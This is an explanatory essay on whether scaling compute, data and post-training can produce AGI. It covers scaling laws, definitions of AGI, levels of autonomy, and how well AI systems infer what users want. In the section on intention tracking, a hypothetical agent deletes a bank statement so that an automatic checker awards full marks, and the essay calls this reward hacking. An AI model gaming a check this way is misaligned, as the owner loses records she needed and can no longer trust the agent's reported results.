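# AI as an autonomous partner that understands human intentions, and whether scaling alone leads to AGI

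## What AGI, scaling and understanding intentions mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. No agreed test for it exists, and companies, survey researchers and academics define the term very differently. Some people hope AGI will be a partner that can carry out a job with little supervision and understand what the person who asked for it wanted. Today's leading candidates grew out of large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers have improved these models in large part by scaling, which means adding computing power, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) while keeping the basic method. Researchers disagree about whether more scaling will produce AGI, and about whether it would enable a system to understand what people intend.

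### How developers make a language model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer collects text, computer code and often images, and cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes an error, called the loss, as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The loss is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The program shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. As models, data and computing power grow, the average loss falls along a smooth curve, which researchers describe with formulas called scaling laws.

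Predicting the next token can require a range of abilities. A model that predicts the last line of a worked bookkeeping example needs something that works like arithmetic, and one that predicts the end of a detective story needs some record of who was where. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026) reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google draws the strong conclusion from this that mastery of language opens the way to an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser also interviewed, objects that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first.

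A freshly pretrained model continues text and does little else reliably. It may follow a request with another request, because lists of requests are common in its training data. Developers therefore show it examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries something, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring tries more likely. For some tasks the score comes from human raters, or from another model trained to imitate them. For others it comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. In both cases, training reinforces whatever raises the score, which may not be what the developer intended.

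A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, but a developer can still improve its answers with more inference compute, the computing power used while the model answers. The model may write pages of reasoning before giving a final answer, or make fifty attempts from which a checker picks the best.

Ordinary software around the model, often called scaffolding, lets it search the web, open files, run code and keep notes between sessions. A model is called an agent when it works with this software in a loop. The model writes a command, the software executes it and returns the result as new text, and the model chooses the next command.

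Developers have lately shifted effort towards the later stages. Gains increasingly come from post-training, the refinement that follows pretraining, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report by the German news site Heise. "Scaling" now refers to more than one activity, so people who argue about it can easily mean different things.

### Strict and broad scaling

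Strict scaling is the claim that larger pretraining runs alone are enough for AGI. Broad scaling is the claim that more pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute, together with incremental improvements, are enough.

Suppose two engineers both expect the first AGI to be a model pretrained with a hundred times today's computing power, then trained by reinforcement learning on millions of office and laboratory tasks, given a notes file and allowed to reason for hours at a time. One concludes that scaling alone will not produce AGI, since the pretrained model would be useless without everything added afterwards. The other concludes that it will, since every component already exists and only needs to grow. No experiment could settle their disagreement, because they predict the same machine. Both can be right, since the first is denying strict scaling and the second is affirming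 broad scaling.

Most of the current dispute concerns the broad claim. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers, describes a camp of "scaling maximalists" who hold a generous version of that claim. They allow for better algorithms along the way but consider them incidental compared with more computing power. They also count on AI systems to help with AI research.

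The weakness of the broad claim is that "incremental" is vague. A notes file that the scaffolding feeds back to the model each morning clearly counts as incremental. In continual learning, a model changes its own parameters after each day's work and so gains lasting skills, which looks to many people like a new ability. Many designs fall between these two, and both defenders and critics of scaling could cite them as evidence for their side. A forecast that "scaling will be enough" is therefore informative only if the forecaster says beforehand which changes would count against it.

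### Definitions of AGI

AGI is as hard to define as scaling. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined it in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans". The charter's definition at least suggests a measure, which is paid work. It also requires autonomy, so a brilliant system that acted only when prompted would not obviously qualify.

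*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes "Levels of AGI", criticises defining AGI by economic value. Some tasks that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creation, have no clear price. Such a definition also seems to require someone to deploy the system, which law or custom may prevent even when the system could do the work. The paper replaces the single threshold with two scales. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, and performance is how well it handles them compared with adults who have the relevant skill. A general system is "Competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of those adults on most cognitive tasks, "Expert" at the 90th, "Exceptional" at the 99th and "Superhuman" when it outperforms everyone. The level below Competent is "Emerging", which means equal to or somewhat better than an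 unskilled person, and the paper placed the ChatGPT of 2023 there. A system must be able to learn new tasks and know when to ask for help, but physical skills are optional.

Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks make up "most" in this scheme, or what share of tasks is required. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticize the scheme for treating a system as either narrow or general, and that they propose five degrees of generality instead.

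Surveys of researchers use another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom coined it for a survey published in 2016, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, to mean a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Katja Grace and her co-authors kept the name but made the definition stricter, as they acknowledged in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) says HLMI is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than ...". It asked respondents to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. The two definitions are easy to confuse, and Sarma and colleagues at one point attribute the older, weaker wording to the newer survey.

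The same system can meet one of these definitions and fail others. An AI system could do most desk work as well as an average professional and learn new tasks, but cost twice as much. It would be Competent AGI under the scheme of Morris and colleagues. It would fall short of the definition in OpenAI's charter because it matches people without outperforming them. It would fall far short of HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it, because it is too expensive and can't do many tasks. Small changes in wording also affect people's forecasts. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the forecast date was about 70 years later, although the two events sound nearly the same.

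Musser's article clears up some of this by pointing out that generality and level of skill are independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first language models were general but clumsy. Agüera y Arcas looks mainly at generality and holds that AGI arrived years ago. OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was close with its model Astra. This section's working definition, AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, requires both generality and skill and is closest to Competent AGI.

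### What an autonomous partner adds to a capable tool

A highly capable system may still act only when someone prompts it, so Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from capability, based on how a person and a system divide the work. Their scale runs from level 0, where no AI is used, to level 5. The last column of the table below applies each level to the same job, organizing a company's accounts folder.

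| Level | Division of work | General system that makes it likely | The accounts folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | The person controls the task and automates dull sub-tasks | None needed; narrow AI is enough | The owner selects files and has the software rename them |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only on request | Emerging AGI | The owner asks for a list of likely duplicates and deletes them herself |
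| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Competent AGI | They agree on a layout together and share out the sorting |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads; the person guides it or does sub-tasks | Expert AGI | The AI proposes the layout, does the sorting and has the owner fetch a missing invoice |
| 5. Agent | The AI works fully autonomously | Exceptional AGI | The owner states the goal and returns to a finished folder |

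The third column shows what Morris and colleagues expected. Greater capability makes a level of autonomy possible but doesn't require it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) goes further and treats autonomy as a design decision. On this view, a developer can give a mediocre model a lot of freedom or an excellent one very little. The paper's example keeps the model, the tools and the user's request the same and changes only the user's role.

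The term "autonomous partner" combines two roles that other schemes separate. *From Prompts to Context* (2026) places the partner between the tool and the autonomous agent. In that scheme, a partner helps to shape the problem while a person guides it, whereas an agent receives a high-level goal and plans the rest. An autonomous partner would have the agent's freedom and the partner's attention to what the person wants. This combination is demanding because a system with more freedom makes more decisions that nobody spelled out. The owner of the accounts folder decides what happens to each file when she uses a tool, but when she gives an agent a one-sentence goal, it makes several hundred decisions on her behalf.

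Morris and colleagues saw this difficulty. They suggest that the three highest levels may work well only if a system can learn when to ask for help and can model the minds of its users (theory of mind). In their description, a full agent also acts as people would want without constant oversight and consults them when necessary. They argue for these requirements without testing them, but it is hard to see how delegation on that scale could go well without them.

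### Three abilities behind "understands what I want"

Intention tracking means inferring what a person wants, updating that inference as their wants change, asking when unsure, and acting on the result. Each of these abilities can fail separately. For example, a user might ask an agent that can move, rename and delete files to "clean up this folder before the audit".

Deleting half the files would satisfy the literal request for a tidier folder. But the request mentions an audit, and an auditor has to trace each figure to a document, so the owner presumably wants records that are complete, easy to find and unaltered. The folder holds further clues. Last year's accounts follow a certain layout, and a memo lists documents that the firm must keep for seven years. Intention inference means working out the goal from such words, actions and context. The goal may also change. If the owner writes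 at noon that the auditor will look at two years instead of one, files that were unnecessary that morning are now needed as evidence.

An assistant cannot settle every question from the clues. The folder contains two versions of the March ledger that differ in one figure, and nothing shows which is final. A good assistant notices this and asks. It must not ask about everything, though, since an owner who has to answer 400 questions might as well have sorted the folder herself. A rough rule is to ask when *p* × *L* exceeds *c*, where *p* is the chance that the best guess is wrong, *L* is the loss from that mistake and *c* is the loss from interrupting the owner. If the agent has a 20% chance of deleting the wrong ledger, and rebuilding it would take ten hours, the expected loss is two hours, far more than the minute a question takes. Guessing is fine for a choice between two styles of file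 name. The rule works only if the agent estimates *p* well. An overconfident system will see no reason to ask, which is why Morris and colleagues connect asking for help with a model's awareness of its own limits.

The agent then has to act on what it has worked out, even when another action would score better. Suppose its training rewarded folders with no duplicates and no unresolved discrepancies, and one bank statement does not agree with the ledger. If the agent deletes the statement, the discrepancy disappears and an automatic checker gives full marks. Keeping the statement and flagging the problem would lower the score but give the owner what she needed. Deleting it would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while failing at what the measure stood for. An agent could do this even if it could describe the owner's wishes perfectly when asked.

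An owner might want the statement gone. A system could understand her intention accurately and still either help her hide the statement or refuse, so whether it should help is a separate question from whether it understands what she wants.

The folder example also shows why intention tracking fits awkwardly into the debate about scaling. Inferring what someone wants and asking when unsure are capabilities, much like arithmetic or translation, and Morris and colleagues want any AGI benchmark to include tests of theory of mind and of knowing when to ask. But whether a system acts on the wish it infers depends on what its training rewarded as well as on its capabilities. A larger model may be better at recognizing that the owner needs the bank statement, and also better at finding ways to please the checker. This leads to an argument, separate from the dispute over AGI, that more data and computing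 power might never reveal what people intend.

Opinions on whether scaling will lead to AGI fall into three broad groups. Some people think more compute for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, along with incremental improvements, will be enough. Others expect scaling to provide much of the progress but think researchers must first add a few missing abilities, such as continual learning. The most sceptical think today's approach has limits that scaling and patching can't remove, and that AGI will need a different kind of system.

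## The case that scaling is enough

The view that scaling will be enough is older than ChatGPT. Its supporters first cited a pattern in the history of AI research, and from 2020 they could also cite measurements of language models. Nearly all of them defend broad scaling. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern came closest to the strict version in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), but still expected developers to put a large pretrained model inside a system that learns by reinforcement.

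### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power had far outperformed methods that rely on human expertise. In chess, most researchers tried to give programs the knowledge of strong players, but the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 won through massive search. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, teams in the 1970s that encoded facts about words and the human vocal tract lost to teams that used statistics and far more computation. Computer vision researchers later replaced their hand-designed edge and shape detectors with neural networks.

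Sutton's explanation rests on the falling cost of computation. A research project lasts a few years, and researchers tend to treat their computing power as fixed, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what experts know. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes far cheaper. Methods that can use the extra computation then do better, while built-in knowledge makes a program more complicated and harder to scale up. Sutton named search and learning as two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

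The essay fits broad scaling better than strict scaling. Pretraining and reinforcement learning are both forms of learning, and a model that makes fifty attempts at a problem and keeps the best one is doing a simple search. But Sutton did not mention language models or say which learning method would reach AGI. He also wanted systems that make discoveries as people do, instead of containing what people have discovered. Language models first learn from what people have written, and Sutton later criticized this approach.

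His examples come from fields with a clear measure of success, such as winning a game or transcribing a sentence correctly. Betting against computation went badly in those fields. That doesn't show that computation will be enough where success is hard to define, as it is for much of what people would want from an autonomous partner.

### What the scaling laws measure

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI quantified the effect of scale in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models of many sizes and measured their loss on unseen text. The loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and computing power, so each tenfold increase cut it by a roughly constant percentage. Gwern used a similar fit from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. In that fit, the loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.048. A tenfold increase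 therefore lowers the loss by about 10%, and halving the loss takes nearly two million times as much computing power.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) point out in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that by 2017 researchers had found power laws for images and audio as well as text, with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35.

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan's team recommended spending most of any budget increase on a larger model. GPT-3 learned from only about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan's team had extrapolated from the early stages of training, which biased their advice towards large models with short training runs.

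Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, most of them with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and concluded that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. They then built a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. They also fitted a formula to their results:

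*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

Here *L* is the average loss per token after training, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure whether a writer will choose "big" or "large". The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. *A* and *B* set how large these two terms are, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. Hoffmann and colleagues published the values *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations.

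The table applies the formula to Chinchilla and to a model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data.

| | Chinchilla | Tenfold parameters and data |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (*N*) | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens (*D*) | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Training operations (6*ND*) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Loss from limited size | 0.0835 | 0.0382 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.1632 | 0.0856 |
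| Reducible loss (sum of the two) | 0.2467 | 0.1238 |
| Total loss, including *E* | 1.9367 | 1.8138 |

Multiplying the computing power by 100 halves the reducible loss, from about 0.25 to about 0.12. The total loss falls by only 6%, because most of it is the irreducible part, *E*. The geometric mean probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%. A model with no reducible loss would reach 18.5%.

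The constants are less certain than they look. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), partly reconstructed DeepMind's data, refitted the formula and got different values. They also found the published error margins implausibly narrow, which the original team acknowledged. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed that the margins were too narrow by reading the data off DeepMind's published figure. The interval for the exponent that describes how fast the best model size grows with computing power should have been more than forty times as wide. The exponent itself came out near 0.5, which supports the advice to grow parameters and data together.

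The error also affects practical advice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best number of tokens per parameter stays the same as computing power increases only if *a* and *b* are equal. With the published values of 0.34 and 0.28, that number would grow by more than half with each hundredfold increase in computing power.

With different constants, the reducible loss in the worked example still falls by about half, but the amounts change. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to runs on a different collection of web text and obtained *E* = 1.87, *A* = 521, *B* = 1,488 and 0.353 for both exponents. With those values, the same scale-up cuts the reducible loss from 0.155 to 0.069. Both calculations go far beyond the evidence, since 700 billion parameters is more than forty times as many as the largest models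 in DeepMind's fit had. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes DeepMind's data well but predicts less accurately the further it extrapolates in computing power.

### From predicting text to understanding people

Gwern's essay sets out the main argument that gains that sound trivial, such as a rise from 14% to 16%, matter a great deal. It follows a model through training and measures its error at predicting the next character in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A program that guesses at random has an error of 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter occurs brings this down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense, and between 1 and 2 the output sounds human for a few sentences. People given the same task reach about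 0.7.

Once a language model has learned the easy patterns, its remaining mistakes are about things like whether a character is still alive, whether ice cream melts in a freezer, or what each of a dozen scheming dinner guests is trying to achieve. Gwern concludes that the last small improvements in prediction require the most intelligence.

Learning to predict the next word could lead a model to understand other people. In one simple story, Nadia moves the chocolate from the drawer to the cupboard while Tom is out. When Tom comes back for it, he opens the drawer. A model that has not worked out what Tom believes might give the word "drawer" a probability of 0.5, while one that has might give it 0.95. The loss on that word falls from 0.69 to 0.05, but averaged over a story of 200 tokens, the reduction is only 0.003 per token. A model could therefore acquire a basic grasp of other people's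 beliefs while its average loss hardly changed. Similarly, knowing what the writer of an email wants from the recipient, and what the recipient already knows, helps a model predict the next line.

The argument has a gap, because we cannot tell from the total loss which mistakes disappeared. The scale-up in the table lowers the loss by 0.123 per token, almost forty times the reduction in Tom's story. The model may have become better at tracking beliefs, or it may have memorized more names, dates and stock phrases.

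Gwern expects models to do more than memorize because memorizing becomes inefficient. There are 81 million ways to add one four-digit number to another. A small model with little training does best by storing the common sums. With enough examples, a general procedure for addition predicts better and takes up less of the model, so training favours it. Gwern expects reasoning about causes and about people to develop in the same way.

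Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality that produced it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this the compression hypothesis, because a model that cannot store every case has to find a shorter description of what generates the cases. They add that its supporters rely on mathematical results about simplicity whose relevance other researchers dispute.

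Researchers have measured how loss falls with scale and estimated how well people predict text. The claim that the curve will continue is an extrapolation. The claim that loss falls because models represent what people know and want is an inference, and so is the claim that a model would use this knowledge when it acts for someone. The first inference is strongest for a perfect predictor, which could hardly get every question about a character's motives right by luck. Real models always predict imperfectly, and they may have reduced their loss in ways that have little to do with motives. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, a sceptical essay written when GPT-3 was current, makes a related objection. It predicts that larger models will produce more text that sounds like the result of abstract reasoning, and that little will come of it.

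Gwern had similar doubts before 2020 and thought the argument felt like a magic trick. Gwern worried that learning to reason from text might take more text than exists, or that a model might keep absorbing facts forever without learning to reason. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to do so. Gwern estimated that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and that a thousand times more computing power would cut the loss by about another 30%. The first comparison seems to mix units, since 3.3 is in bits and 1.73 is in the natural-logarithm units of the table above. In matching units, GPT-3 cut the loss by about a quarter. This correction helps Gwern's case, because the predicted cut would then be slightly larger than the one that produced GPT-3's surprising ability. But Gwern admitted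 not knowing which abilities the next cut would bring, and knew of nobody who did.

### Why reinforcement learning and inference compute count as scaling

Gwern's "strong scaling hypothesis" holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge if they simply train larger networks. On its own, that is close to strict scaling. But the future system Gwern sketched in 2020 combined a much larger core model with broader training. It would learn from video and robotics as well as text, and practise thousands of tasks by reinforcement learning.

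Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says his version of the scaling hypothesis included reinforcement learning from the start. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), he told Dwarkesh Patel that he still believes a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute". According to it, clever new techniques matter little compared with seven things: the amount of computing power, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, two matters of numerical stability, and a training objective that keeps working at very large scale, such as predicting text or reaching a goal.

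Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is repeating the history of pretraining. As he recalls it, GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction, and what it learned carried over poorly to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. A model given a list of house sizes and prices could continue it by doing a rough linear regression, though it had never seen that exact problem. Developers began reinforcement learning with mathematics contests and have since moved on to code and many other tasks, and Amodei expects the added breadth to improve generalisation again. On this view, a company that trains its model to use spreadsheets is giving it varied practice and does not need to train it on every office program.

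Patel objected that people learn to use a spreadsheet without billions of dollars of practice, so developers may be scaling the wrong kind of learning. Amodei agreed that the difference is a puzzle but guessed that it doesn't matter. A network starts from random numbers, whereas a human brain starts with structure from evolution. Pretraining may therefore correspond partly to evolution and partly to a person's own learning. This is only an analogy, but it gives one reason wasteful training could still produce a capable system.

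Increasing inference compute counts as scaling because developers can substitute it for some training. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, cites experiments with the board game Hex in which about 16 times more computation during play improved performance as much as 10 times more training. If a similar rule held for language models, 10,000 times more inference compute could replace roughly 1,000 times more pretraining. But *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, from the research organization Epoch AI, notes a limit to this substitution: reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks that no amount of inference compute made possible before.

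Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the most explicit case for broad scaling. He estimates that the computing power used for leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude (roughly 3.2 times) a year, and that better algorithms contribute the same gain by getting more out of each operation. Together, these trends would multiply effective computing power by about 10,000 over four years. His best guess for the four years after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is a factor of 100,000, which would require spending on computers at the high end of his range.

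Aschenbrenner adds a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which means removing obstacles that stop a model from using abilities it already has, such as by letting it reason before it answers or giving it tools. He cites results on a set of tasks for agents from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. GPT-4's success rate was 5% with pretraining alone, 20% after OpenAI's first round of post-training, and nearly 40% with later post-training and better tools and scaffolding. The pretrained model was the same in all three cases, so these results are evidence for broad scaling and against strict scaling.

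Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student. He argues that another jump of that size could bring AGI by 2027, meaning a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Failed pessimistic predictions also support his case. In 2021, "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" introduced a benchmark of competition problems and argued that larger models alone would be an impractical route to strong mathematical reasoning. The best score on the benchmark rose from about 5% to 50% within roughly a year, and passed 90% by 2024.

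His argument is weakest where it infers ability from computing power. He can count factors of ten in computing power, but "preschooler" and "high-school student" are impressions of ability, and no fitted curve connects them to an engineer's job. He also lists the lack of long-term memory among the obstacles. Fixing that may require continual learning, which is a stretch to call an incremental improvement.

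### The charge that nothing could refute the claim

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, regards this widening of "scaling" as a trick. In *A new AI scaling law shell game* (November 2024), he complained that the word used to mean predicting a model's performance from its data and computing power, but had come to mean expecting some improvement, of unknown size, from increasing one setting or another. He thought the newer claim, unlike the older one, could not justify a specific and very expensive bet. He also noted that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, beat GPT-4 on only some problems, whereas GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3 on almost everything.

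Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that the claim that scaling will produce new abilities is not falsifiable unless its supporters specify which abilities will appear and at what scale. The claim that loss follows a power law is falsifiable, because the loss could stop falling as models get larger.

Amodei replies that he has held the same hypothesis since 2017. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* accepts this and finds no sign that he has rewritten his earlier view. He also says that performance after reinforcement learning improves steadily with the logarithm of training time, on mathematics contests and a wide variety of other tasks, although Patel pointed out that nobody has published a general law for it. His consistency is a fair defence against the charge that he changed his claim after the fact. But his seven conditions rule out very little, because almost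 any future training method would have an objective that someone could call scalable. They clearly exclude only a long stall that ends when somebody invents a new kind of learning.

Supporters have also made predictions with dates. Aschenbrenner named 2027 and listed what could prove him wrong. For instance, developers might run out of text without finding a substitute, or unhobbling might stop at expert chatbots that can't work alone. Amodei sees a 90% chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" by about 2035. In February 2026 he expected AI to handle software engineering end to end within one or two years. Most of his remaining doubt about the basic technology concerns tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. In 2025 he had predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He says this came true at Anthropic,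 though he calls it a weak criterion because engineers do much more than write code.

If one of these forecasts misses its date, that mainly shows the timing was wrong, and scaling could still be enough. A supporter who has not said how much computing power AGI should take can always argue that ten times more is needed.

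## The case that scaling needs a few missing abilities added

Ilya Sutskever is the best-known researcher who thinks scaling needs a few missing abilities added, partly because he did so much to make scaling popular. He left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which he set up to do research before selling any products.

### Sutskever on how badly models generalise

In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), Sutskever says that researchers tried out ideas from 2012 to 2020, then scaled from about 2020 to 2025. Companies liked scaling because more data and computing power would reliably give a better model, whereas a research project might give nothing. But the supply of pretraining data is finite, and Sutskever doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform what models can do. He concludes that the field has gone back to research, with much bigger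 computers than before.

Part of this dispute is about what to call scaling. Developers had already turned to reinforcement learning, and Sutskever had heard that they were using more computing power for it than for pretraining. He preferred not to call that scaling, but a defender of broad scaling would. His substantive disagreement with Amodei is about generalisation, or how well a model handles problems unlike those in its training. Sutskever thinks models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and that this is the most important thing about them.

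Sutskever is puzzled that models do very well on hard tests yet make mistakes that no competent person would make. For example, a model asked to fix a bug introduces a second one, and when the user complains, it brings back the first. He suspects the cause is the choice of training tasks. Developers pretrain models on all the text they can get, but they have to decide which tasks to build for reinforcement learning, and they are tempted to build ones that resemble the tests they want to do well on. He compares two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who does very well after 100 hours. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, but even more extreme.

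A child who hears or reads 20,000 words a day will have met about 110 million by the age of 15. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly ten thousand times as much text. The child has also spent 15 years seeing and touching things, so comparing only text exaggerates the difference in learning speed, but Sutskever's point still holds that a teenager has far less knowledge than the model and understands it better.

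Evolution might explain this. Amodei suggested that pretraining does some of what evolution did for people, and Sutskever accepts something similar for vision and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and evolution had no time to prepare them for either. Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning. The inference isn't conclusive, since mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as judging quantities and distances. He also concedes that neurons may do more computation than researchers think. If so, part of the gap would come from a shortage of computing power, and more scaling could close that part.

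*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from November 2025, makes a stronger version of the argument with figures from the computer game StarCraft II. DeepMind's AlphaStar first imitated human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have had about 23 years of practice, so people learn the game at least 2,500 times faster. But AlphaStar, unlike GPT-3, had no broad pretraining, so the ratio is weak evidence of how fast a pretrained model learns.

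### Value functions

Sutskever discussed one possible improvement, the value function, in detail. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it produces a solution. The training program then scores the solution and applies that score to every step, so the model learns nothing until it has finished. A value function estimates the final score from the current position, before the model has finished. Chess players use something like it when they lose a piece and know at once that they have blundered.

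Let *V*(*s*) be the expected score from situation *s*. A step from *s* to *s*′ then earns credit of *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*). Suppose an agent is writing a program with a 60% chance of passing its tests, and it chooses an unsuitable library that lowers the chance to 20%. The agent immediately receives a signal of −0.4 for that choice. Patel objected that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had found such estimates hard to learn for long chains of reasoning, because a model often has a wrong idea, goes back and recovers. Sutskever thought this objection showed too little faith in neural networks.

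Sutskever suspects that emotions act as a value function in people. He recalled a patient who stopped feeling any emotion after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. One case retold from memory is weak evidence, and Sutskever treated it as a hint. He also said that AI could do the same things without a value function, only more slowly. A value function would therefore make training more efficient, and a supporter of broad scaling could accept it as an incremental improvement. Sutskever said he had ideas about the deeper problem of generalisation but wouldn't share them, because AI companies no longer discuss such things freely.

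Many people took the interview to mean that scaling was over. Within days Sutskever clarified on X that current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, though "something important" would still be missing, as The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports. He was retreating only slightly from the interview, where he had told Patel that the current approach would "peter out" but that models would go on improving.

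His actions in 2026 fit the same view. In July SSI announced a partnership that will increase its computing power tenfold, and NVIDIA (2026) quotes him as saying that SSI has research "worthy of scaling up". According to The Insider's report on the deal, the research concerns overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) speculated that the resulting model might change its own parameters while in use, but SSI has not confirmed this. Outsiders can't judge the research because SSI keeps it secret. NVIDIA invested after seeing some of it, but NVIDIA also has a financial interest in the plan to scale up because it sells the computers.

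### Learning on the job

Sutskever thinks the term AGI has misled people, because a human being doesn't qualify as an AGI. People lack most of the knowledge that the world's jobs require and learn what they need as they go. He imagines a superintelligence as a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Such a system would need continual learning.

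The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had already made this his main reason for expecting AGI later than many of his guests. In a June essay, Patel (2025) argued that large companies hold back from using language models because it is hard to get ordinary humanlike work out of them, not because managers are stodgy. He had spent over a hundred hours using language models to build small tools for his podcast. He compared the problem to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once, sending them away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes. No set of notes would be good enough, because players improve by trying, listening and adjusting.

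Developers were paying for training tasks that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel (2025) added in December that this money is wasted if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. Amodei can avoid this dilemma because he values those tasks as varied practice, not only for the particular skills they teach.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar complaint on Patel's podcast in October 2025, when he put AGI about a decade away. He said a user can't tell a model something once and expect it to remember. He suggested that people turn the day's events into lasting knowledge while they sleep, and that models have no equivalent.

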